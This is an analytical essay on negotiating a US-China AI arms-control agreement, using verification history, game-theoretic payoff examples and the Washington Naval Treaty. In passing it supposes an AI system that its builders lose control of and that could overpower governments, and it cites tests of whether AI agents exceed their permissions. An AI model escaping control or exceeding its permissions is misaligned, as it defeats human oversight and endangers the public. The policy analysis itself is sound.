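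Iraq shows how dangerous secrecy can be. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces and the offices of his security service. That service both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam's life, and the CIA had placed its people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting Saddam. That conclusion is harder to accept, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and may not have been satisfied with disarmament.

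The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off arose in some very important races. But that share doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Much of the evidence comes from what officials wrote at the time, and an official who disliked an agreement for other reasons could have used the risk of spying as an excuse.

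Politics affects how much inspection a state demands. Daley cites the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every remaining doubt as proof that cheating was undetectable.

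Daley thinks AI lies somewhere between missiles and biological weapons in how hard it is to inspect. A large data centre is easy to see, but it may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers at once. An inspector who checked the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can gather chips for a large project, where its shortages are, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. China's government is more secretive than America's, so the United States would have a greater need for inspections, which China would probably fear more.

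Better technology will not necessarily solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argues that better monitoring can make agreements harder if it helps spies more than it helps inspectors. AI increases the danger because a state could store records that look harmless today and have a stronger model analyse them later. Daley wants monitoring systems that answer only the agreed question and let the inspected state check what they have collected. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a laboratory's code on the spot and report only whether the laboratory had kept the rules. Such systems would be the AI equivalent of the missile sensor, but nobody has shown that they would be secure against a determined government.

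### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries instead build the best model together. They think disarmament would sacrifice too many civilian benefits. Sharing a model would sacrifice little by comparison, but neither side could trust the other to share its best one.

The laboratory would start as a merger of leading American and Chinese companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would hire the best researchers from both countries, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it until it had more computing power than anyone else. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, each suited to one country's politics and values. The two countries would split the compute for running the model roughly equally, because having the same model is little use to a state whose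 rival can run 10,000 times as many copies.

If the joint laboratory worked, neither country would have to fear that the other was about to pull far ahead. Goldstein and Salib also expect the laboratory to be more careful than companies in a race. It would solve the problem of one country sharing an inferior model, because Chinese and American researchers would build the best model together.

Washington would find the equal division of compute very hard to accept. If the compute for running models is distributed like the AI compute added since 2022 (72% in the United States and 10% in China), an equal split would give each country 41%, and the United States would have to transfer about 43% of its share. It could not take back chips it had sent to China if the arrangement collapsed. It could instead keep the chips at home for China to use remotely, but then it could cut off China's access.

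The laboratory would also have to remain the best in the world. Anthropic has the strongest public model in December 2026, so merging OpenAI with DeepSeek would not guarantee that. The governments would have to outspend all other companies, bring them into the project, or hold them back. Each country could also secretly adapt its copy of the model for military use, so the two countries might become unequal even though they started with the same model.

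The laboratory would reduce one motive for a secret rival project, the fear of falling behind, but a government that wanted to get ahead would still have reason to start one. The secret project could begin with everything the laboratory had already learned. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, a secret project with a tenth of the laboratory's researchers and a tenth of its research compute would advance a tenth as fast on its own. If it also received all the laboratory's results and added its own discoveries, it could be about five weeks ahead after a year. Its lead would be smaller if it repeated some of the laboratory's work.

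A five-week head start would matter little if AI progress stayed at its present speed. But if AI made research 20 times faster, as in Shulman and Armstrong's scenario, those five weeks would bring about two years of progress at the present rate. The other country would struggle to respond if it had closed its own laboratories.

Large secret projects would probably be easier to notice than they are now, because most of the leading researchers and newest chips would be in one known organisation. A small project would be harder to find, and each government would still want inspections to rule one out.

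## Does the leader or the follower pay more for an agreement?

Even if neither side could cheat, two unequal rivals would still have to decide what happens to the gap between them. A rule that treats both states alike takes away some of the leader's advantage, while one that freezes them at their current levels leaves the follower in second place. The table applies four limits to State A, which has 10 units of compute, and State B, which has 2.

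| Limit | A's compute | B's compute | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 10 | 2 | B gives up its chance of catching up |
| Both cut by half | 5 | 1 | A gives up more units, but B is as far behind as before |
| Equal cap of 2 units | 2 | 2 | A leaves four-fifths of its chips idle |
| Equal cap of 6 units | 6 | 2, rising to 6 | A gives up 4 units now and its lead later |

An agreement to publish all algorithms resembles an equal cap, because it ends the leader's advantage in one input and takes little from the follower. Whether either side would accept such terms depends on what it expects from racing instead.

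### How danger makes room for a deal

In an example with invented numbers, a race ends in disaster with probability *d*, and a disaster is worth −100 to each side. Otherwise, one side wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. The leader wins 80% of the races that avoid disaster, and the follower wins 20%. For a side that wins a fraction *p* of those races, the expected value of racing is 100 × [(1 − *d*)*p* − *d*].

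If *d* is 0.1, racing is worth 62 to the leader (0.9 × 80 − 10) and 8 to the follower (0.9 × 20 − 10). An agreement removes the danger and lets the two sides divide the full 100. The leader rejects an equal split, because 50 is less than 62, but both sides gain from any split that gives the leader between 62 and 92.

That range is 30 points wide, and it exists only because of the danger. If *d* were 0, racing would be worth 80 to the leader and 20 to the follower, and no division of 100 could make both better off. Each extra percentage point of danger lowers the value of racing by 1.8 points for the leader and 1.2 points for the follower. When *d* is above about 0.17, the leader prefers even an equal split to a race.

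| Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing to the leader at *d* = 0.1 | Leader's shares that suit both sides at *d* = 0.1 | Danger above which the leader accepts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44 | 44 to 74 | 6% |
| 80% | 62 | 62 to 92 | 17% |
| 95% | 75.5 | 75.5 to 100 | 23% |
| 100% | 80 | 80 to 100 | 25% |

A leader demands more as its lead grows, but even one that is certain to win accepts half if it puts the risk of disaster above 25%. Its estimate of that risk therefore matters as much as its lead. A government with an 80% chance of winning values the race at about 76 if it puts the risk at 2%, but at 44 if it puts the risk at 20%.

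A leader worried enough to settle for half can offer the follower less than that. In the example, a race is worth nothing to the follower at a danger of 17%, so the follower would gain from even a very small share. It might still refuse such an offer, since states often care about their rank as well as what they receive.

The two sides may also disagree about who is likely to win. If the leader puts its own chance at 90% and the follower puts its own at 50%, racing with a danger of *d* = 0.1 seems worth 71 to the leader and 35 to the follower. These add up to 106, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Similar optimism on both sides hurt the Baruch Plan. In the example, the two sides could agree again if both thought the danger was above 12%.

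Fear of defeat makes a mutual agreement more attractive and a one-sided pause less so. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes its warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Suppose losing the race is as bad as a disaster, at −100. At *d* = 0.1, racing is then worth only 44 to the leader, so it would accept an equal split. But if it stopped alone and lost for certain, it would get −100, so it would rather race than stop alone at almost any level of danger.

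American officials usually talk about a one-sided pause. The Center for American Progress quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026 that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". This is a good reason not to pause alone, but it does not show that a mutual agreement would be worse than a race.

### Is the race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, at least for superintelligence, the leader could not reasonably prefer a race, as the bargaining example supposes it might. They address Americans who want a crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb, and accept two assumptions behind that idea. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and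 care above all about their own survival.

On these assumptions, a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project of that size. Or the rival might expect to win, which would mean the race is close and leaves no time for safety.

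The winner could also lose control of the system it built. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers would be just as dangerous to its own state. To give a decisive advantage, it would also have to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which would make it harder to control. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it might be able to overpower their own government, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

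Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does but will race if the other races. In the better-known *prisoner's dilemma*, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which does not fit their description.)

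With these payoffs, a state needs very little trust in its rival to prefer holding back. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, holding back is worth 10*t* and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*). Holding back is better whenever *t* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

Another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In this example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that China will build it with 20% probability if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States would then go ahead. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%, which requires 90% confidence in China's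 restraint, compared with 11% in the table of payoffs. The threshold is higher because being first protects the United States from China here, whereas racing alone gains it very little in the table.

The leader would rather sign an agreement that gives it most of the benefits, but the follower would have more reason to break it. Suppose that, in the bargaining example, a state that secretly raced while its rival held back was sure to win unless there was a disaster. If the danger of disaster is 10% (*d* = 0.1), that state would get 80, more than half of the prize, so an equal split would leave both sides in a prisoner's dilemma. An equal split produces a trust dilemma only if the danger is above 25%. If the leader gets 80 and the follower 20, the danger has to be above 40%, because the follower has so much more to gain by cheating.

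The argument of *The Manhattan Trap* therefore depends on the danger being high. It may well be, since Katzke and Futerman count war and the collapse of democracy as well as loss of control. But a government can rationally discount some of these dangers. Chinese leaders would not regard the end of American democracy as a loss, and James Fearon doubts that advanced AI would make a disarming strike reliable. If he is right, the danger of a preventive war is smaller, but there is also less reason to race.

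Katzke and Futerman's assumption about verification, that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, has held up poorly. In 2026, the companies closest to superintelligence sell general-purpose models and use the same models for AI research. Outside observers cannot tell whether a data centre is building the next model or serving customers, as the New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out.

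### When one side is ahead

*The Manhattan Trap* gives both states the same payoffs, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one state to be ahead. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely. A state that pauses slows down but can still win. If both pause, the leader has the same chance of winning as if both raced.

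The main variable, *C*, is how bad a disaster is compared with how good a safe victory is. If *C* is 5, a disaster is five times as bad as a safe victory is good. The table gives results from the paper's formulas for a race in which the winner takes everything and a lead matters a lot.

| Leader's chance if both do the same | Both race | Result in between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 1.6 | From 1.6 to 8.9, both race or both pause, depending on trust | *C* above 8.9 |
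| 80% | *C* below 2.9 | From 2.9 to 3.1, only the leader pauses | *C* above 3.1 |
| 90% | *C* below 1.0 | From 1.0 to 3.7, only the leader pauses | *C* above 3.7 |

In the bargaining example, *C* is 1 and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. In this model, both sides would race, even though both would be better off if both paused. If the leader pauses, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 53% by racing alone. So an agreement that benefits both sides is not enough if neither can detect or punish cheating.

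A trust dilemma appears only when the two sides are fairly close. A leader that is very far ahead may pause whatever the follower does, since it will probably win anyway, but the follower must fear disaster more before it will pause too. If the sides are equal, both can pause once *C* reaches 1.6. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the follower won't pause until *C* reaches 3.7. This resembles the middle-gap result in *The IAEA Solution*, though here it is the follower that loses interest as the gap grows.

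Reducing the value of victory makes an agreement easier to reach. If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, a follower with a 20% chance agrees to pause at a *C* of 1.9 instead of 3.1. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* similarly argues that Washington should reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. Chinese leaders might then feel able to take more precautions. President Trump has done the opposite by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", as The New Indian Express notes.

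Roussel and colleagues model a single decision, in which a mutual pause only delays the race. A follower can accept such a pause much more easily than a permanent freeze. In the bargaining example, a safe race with the same odds would be worth 80 to the leader and 20 to the follower, compared with 62 and 8 for a dangerous one. A permanent freeze would take away the follower's 20% chance of winning, so the follower would need a guaranteed share of at least 8 to accept it.

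### What American proposals offer China

The best-known American proposal of 2026 would have China accept restraint without offering it a larger share. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out three steps to slow AI development. Anthropic and other companies would let outside evaluators work in their laboratories, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

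According to The New Indian Express, the third step has four levels for China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, which Amodei compares to the Cold War limits on missiles. Countries could count missiles by satellite, but nobody has a reliable way to measure from outside how fast a laboratory's models are improving one another.

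Amodei also wants the United States to stay as far ahead as possible, so that it has room to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and preventing the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restated the aim as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". It called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing partly that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

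The bargaining example shows why this may appeal more to the United States than to China. Suppose that slower development cuts the danger from 10% to 5%, while stricter export controls cut China's chance of winning from 20% to 10%. The value of the race then rises from 62 to 80.5 for the United States and falls from 8 to 4.5 for China. Slower development alone would have raised the value for China to 14, but the export controls more than cancel that gain.

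Amodei could reply that most of his plan does not need China's consent. The United States can adopt the first two steps alone and, if ChinaTalk is right, would probably keep its lead. But limits that both countries must obey, such as a ceiling on self-improvement, do need China's consent.

The Trump administration puts more weight on staying ahead. Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", and David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, argued that with an American lead of six to nine months, "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic took a similar view in a May 2026 essay on the rivalry in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid squandering their advantage.

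In the bargaining example, a leader that fears it might lose has more reason to negotiate, because the race is worth less to it. In American politics, reports of Chinese progress have usually had the opposite effect. Qian argues that anxiety about China leads people to seize on signs of Chinese strength, and warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. Vagle (2026) likewise argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect a slowdown to hand victory to China misjudge what Beijing can do. If Qian and Vagle are right, the United States can safely slow down on its own, but it also has less need to make concessions for an agreement.

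### China's objections to second place

Chinese officials and commentators have noticed that Amodei's plan combines cooperation with containment. The commerce ministry called his September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The state-run China Daily wrote that the plan was meant "to blunt China's AI advance" (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

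A commentary in Global Times, another state-run newspaper, extends the charge to arms control in general. Its author, who directs an institute at Fudan University, warns that the language of arms control could "entrench existing technological disparities" in international rules. He writes that China will not give up its right to develop advanced technology.

These objections have some force. A freeze in 2026 would leave the United States with better models than China and several times as much compute. The complaint is about more than prestige, because a state that permanently stays behind has to trust the leader not to exploit its advantage. Some in Beijing also associate arms control with losing. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a conversation in which a Chinese counterpart responded to a mention of American and Soviet nuclear coordination by saying that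 it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

State media commentators also describe what China might accept, however, though their commentary is not a negotiating position. The Fudan director supports mutual limits in principle and suggests starting with incident reports, emergency communication, human control of critical systems, and tests of whether AI agents exceed their permissions. China Daily says the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. These measures would barely change the gap between the two countries, so they avoid the question of who should be ahead, as does the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

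Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will not agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal, and in their subtitle they propose trading throttling for pacing. The obvious targets are chips, rented computing power and access to American models, all of which American companies supply or could supply.

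The threat would work by making a race less attractive to China. Suppose the danger is 10% and throttling would cut the follower's chance of winning from 20% to 10%. A race would then be worth −1 to the follower instead of 8, so the follower would have more reason to settle. A race would also be worth more to the leader, 71 instead of 62. But if lost sales and Chinese retaliation would outweigh that 9-point gain for the United States, Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington was bluffing. China could retaliate by withholding technologies in which it dominates world production.

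A threat that works and does the leader little harm creates the opposite problem. A leader that can get 71 by throttling its rival has no reason to accept less, so equality becomes even less likely. Throttling can get China to negotiate, but it also tempts the United States to offer China the second place it says it will refuse. To avoid this, the United States would have to promise in advance to end its restrictions if China kept its side of the agreement.

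The United States has already used much of this leverage. Since November 2026 it has restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres as well as direct sales. It could now offer to relax those controls, but this would resemble the "chips for safety" deal that it rejected in 2024. The leverage may also shrink over time. The Fudan director expects China to respond to restrictions by strengthening its own industry, and the United States cannot withhold chips that Huawei can make itself.

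### The Washington Naval Treaty

States have sometimes signed arms agreements that openly set unequal limits. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 battleships and battlecruisers, including many still under construction, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of such ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy received 175,000 tons each. The five countries also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

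Japan had wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times as strong as the defending one. At 70%, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as strong as Japan's. At 60%, it would be 1.67 times as strong, which by this reasoning left Japan vulnerable.

Japan signed because a naval race would have been worse. The navy was taking about a third of the national budget, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought Japan could never outbuild the United States. In return for Japan's lower rank, the United States also promised not to fortify Guam or the Philippines any further, and Britain made a similar promise about Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, their fleets would find it hard to fight in Japanese waters.

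American codebreakers were also reading the Japanese delegation's messages and saw that Tokyo would settle for a 60% ratio if it had to. In terms of the bargaining example, the leader knew the follower's minimum and had no reason to offer much more. This was good bargaining, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio.

Katō Kanji, an admiral at the conference who was not related to the minister, argued that a country with huge industries could expand its navy quickly in a war, so a poorer country needed equal strength in peacetime. The treaty limited ships but not shipyards. His objection applies closely to AI, because an equal cap on computing power would leave the United States and its allies with most of the world's ability to make advanced chips, and with an advantage if the agreement collapsed.

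The treaty held for several years, but the powers competed instead in cruisers and other ships whose total tonnage it did not limit. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the ratios to those ships. It gave Japan slightly better terms in some classes but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. Japanese opponents accused their government of overruling the navy, and in November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who later died of his wounds. Officers who opposed the treaties gained control of the navy over the next few years, while Japan's conquest of Manchuria in 1931 and 1932 damaged its relations with the other powers.

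In 1934 Japan demanded equality, which Britain and the United States refused. On 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and the limits ended on 31 December 1936. Japan was by then designing the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as large as the treaty allowed.

The naval balance had shifted toward Japan, because Congress paid for few new warships in the 1920s while Japan built close to its limits. The Japanese navy was therefore stronger in practice than the ratio implied, which encouraged officers who thought Japan could do better without a treaty. But the United States still had far more industry. In 1940 Congress approved a huge expansion of the fleet, and Japanese planners estimated that their navy would fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944. This forecast and the American oil embargo were among the pressures to attack early.

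Katō Tomosaburō was therefore right that Japan would lose an unlimited race, and the treaty served Japan better than many of its officers believed. A fairer ratio might not have saved the treaty, because the army's ambitions in China would have caused conflict with the United States anyway, and Japan's demand for equality was partly a result of that conflict.

### Promises when power is shifting

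An agreement on AI would face the same difficulty over a much shorter period. Suppose the leader and follower in the bargaining example agree on a split of 75 to 25 when the danger of a race is 10%. The follower keeps its promise until its chance of winning reaches 39%, because until then racing is worth less than 25 to it. The leader keeps its promise until the follower's chance falls below 6%, when racing becomes worth more than 75 to the leader.

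Each side can foresee this. If the follower expects to fall further behind, it knows that the leader's promise will be worth little later and may prefer to race while it still has a chance. If the leader expects the follower to catch up, it may prefer to race while it is still ahead. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, because both sides may want the agreement today and intend to keep it, but neither can bind its future government.

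The problem is worse if keeping the promise itself shifts power. Suppose the United States sends China chips every year in return for restraint, and each shipment adds five percentage points to China's chance of winning. After four shipments, that chance has risen from 20% to 40%, and racing is worth 26 to China, more than the 25 it gets from the agreement. The United States would want to stop after the third shipment. China would expect this and might leave the agreement even earlier.

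A leader that shares its algorithms could shift power to the follower, while a follower that closes its laboratories shifts power to the leader. A better agreement would require concessions from both sides that keep their relative strength about the same, or that they can quickly reverse.

An agreement can survive larger changes in the follower's chance of winning when the danger is higher. At a danger of 10%, the 75 to 25 split holds while that chance is between 6% and 39%. At 5%, it holds only between 16% and 32%. An agreement that gives researchers time to make AI safer would therefore also make a race more attractive, which could end the cooperation that reduced the danger. This is less worrying because the race would be safer too.

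Negotiators could also change the terms as the gap changes. Under a short agreement, each side would have to predict less. A ratio that moved slowly towards equality would answer China's objection to permanent second place. The United States would have to accept losing its lead by a known date, and China would have to believe that the United States would not withdraw just before then. The naval powers had planned to renegotiate at a conference in 1935. Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the existing treaty a year before the conference opened, and walked out in January 1936 when the others again refused it equality.
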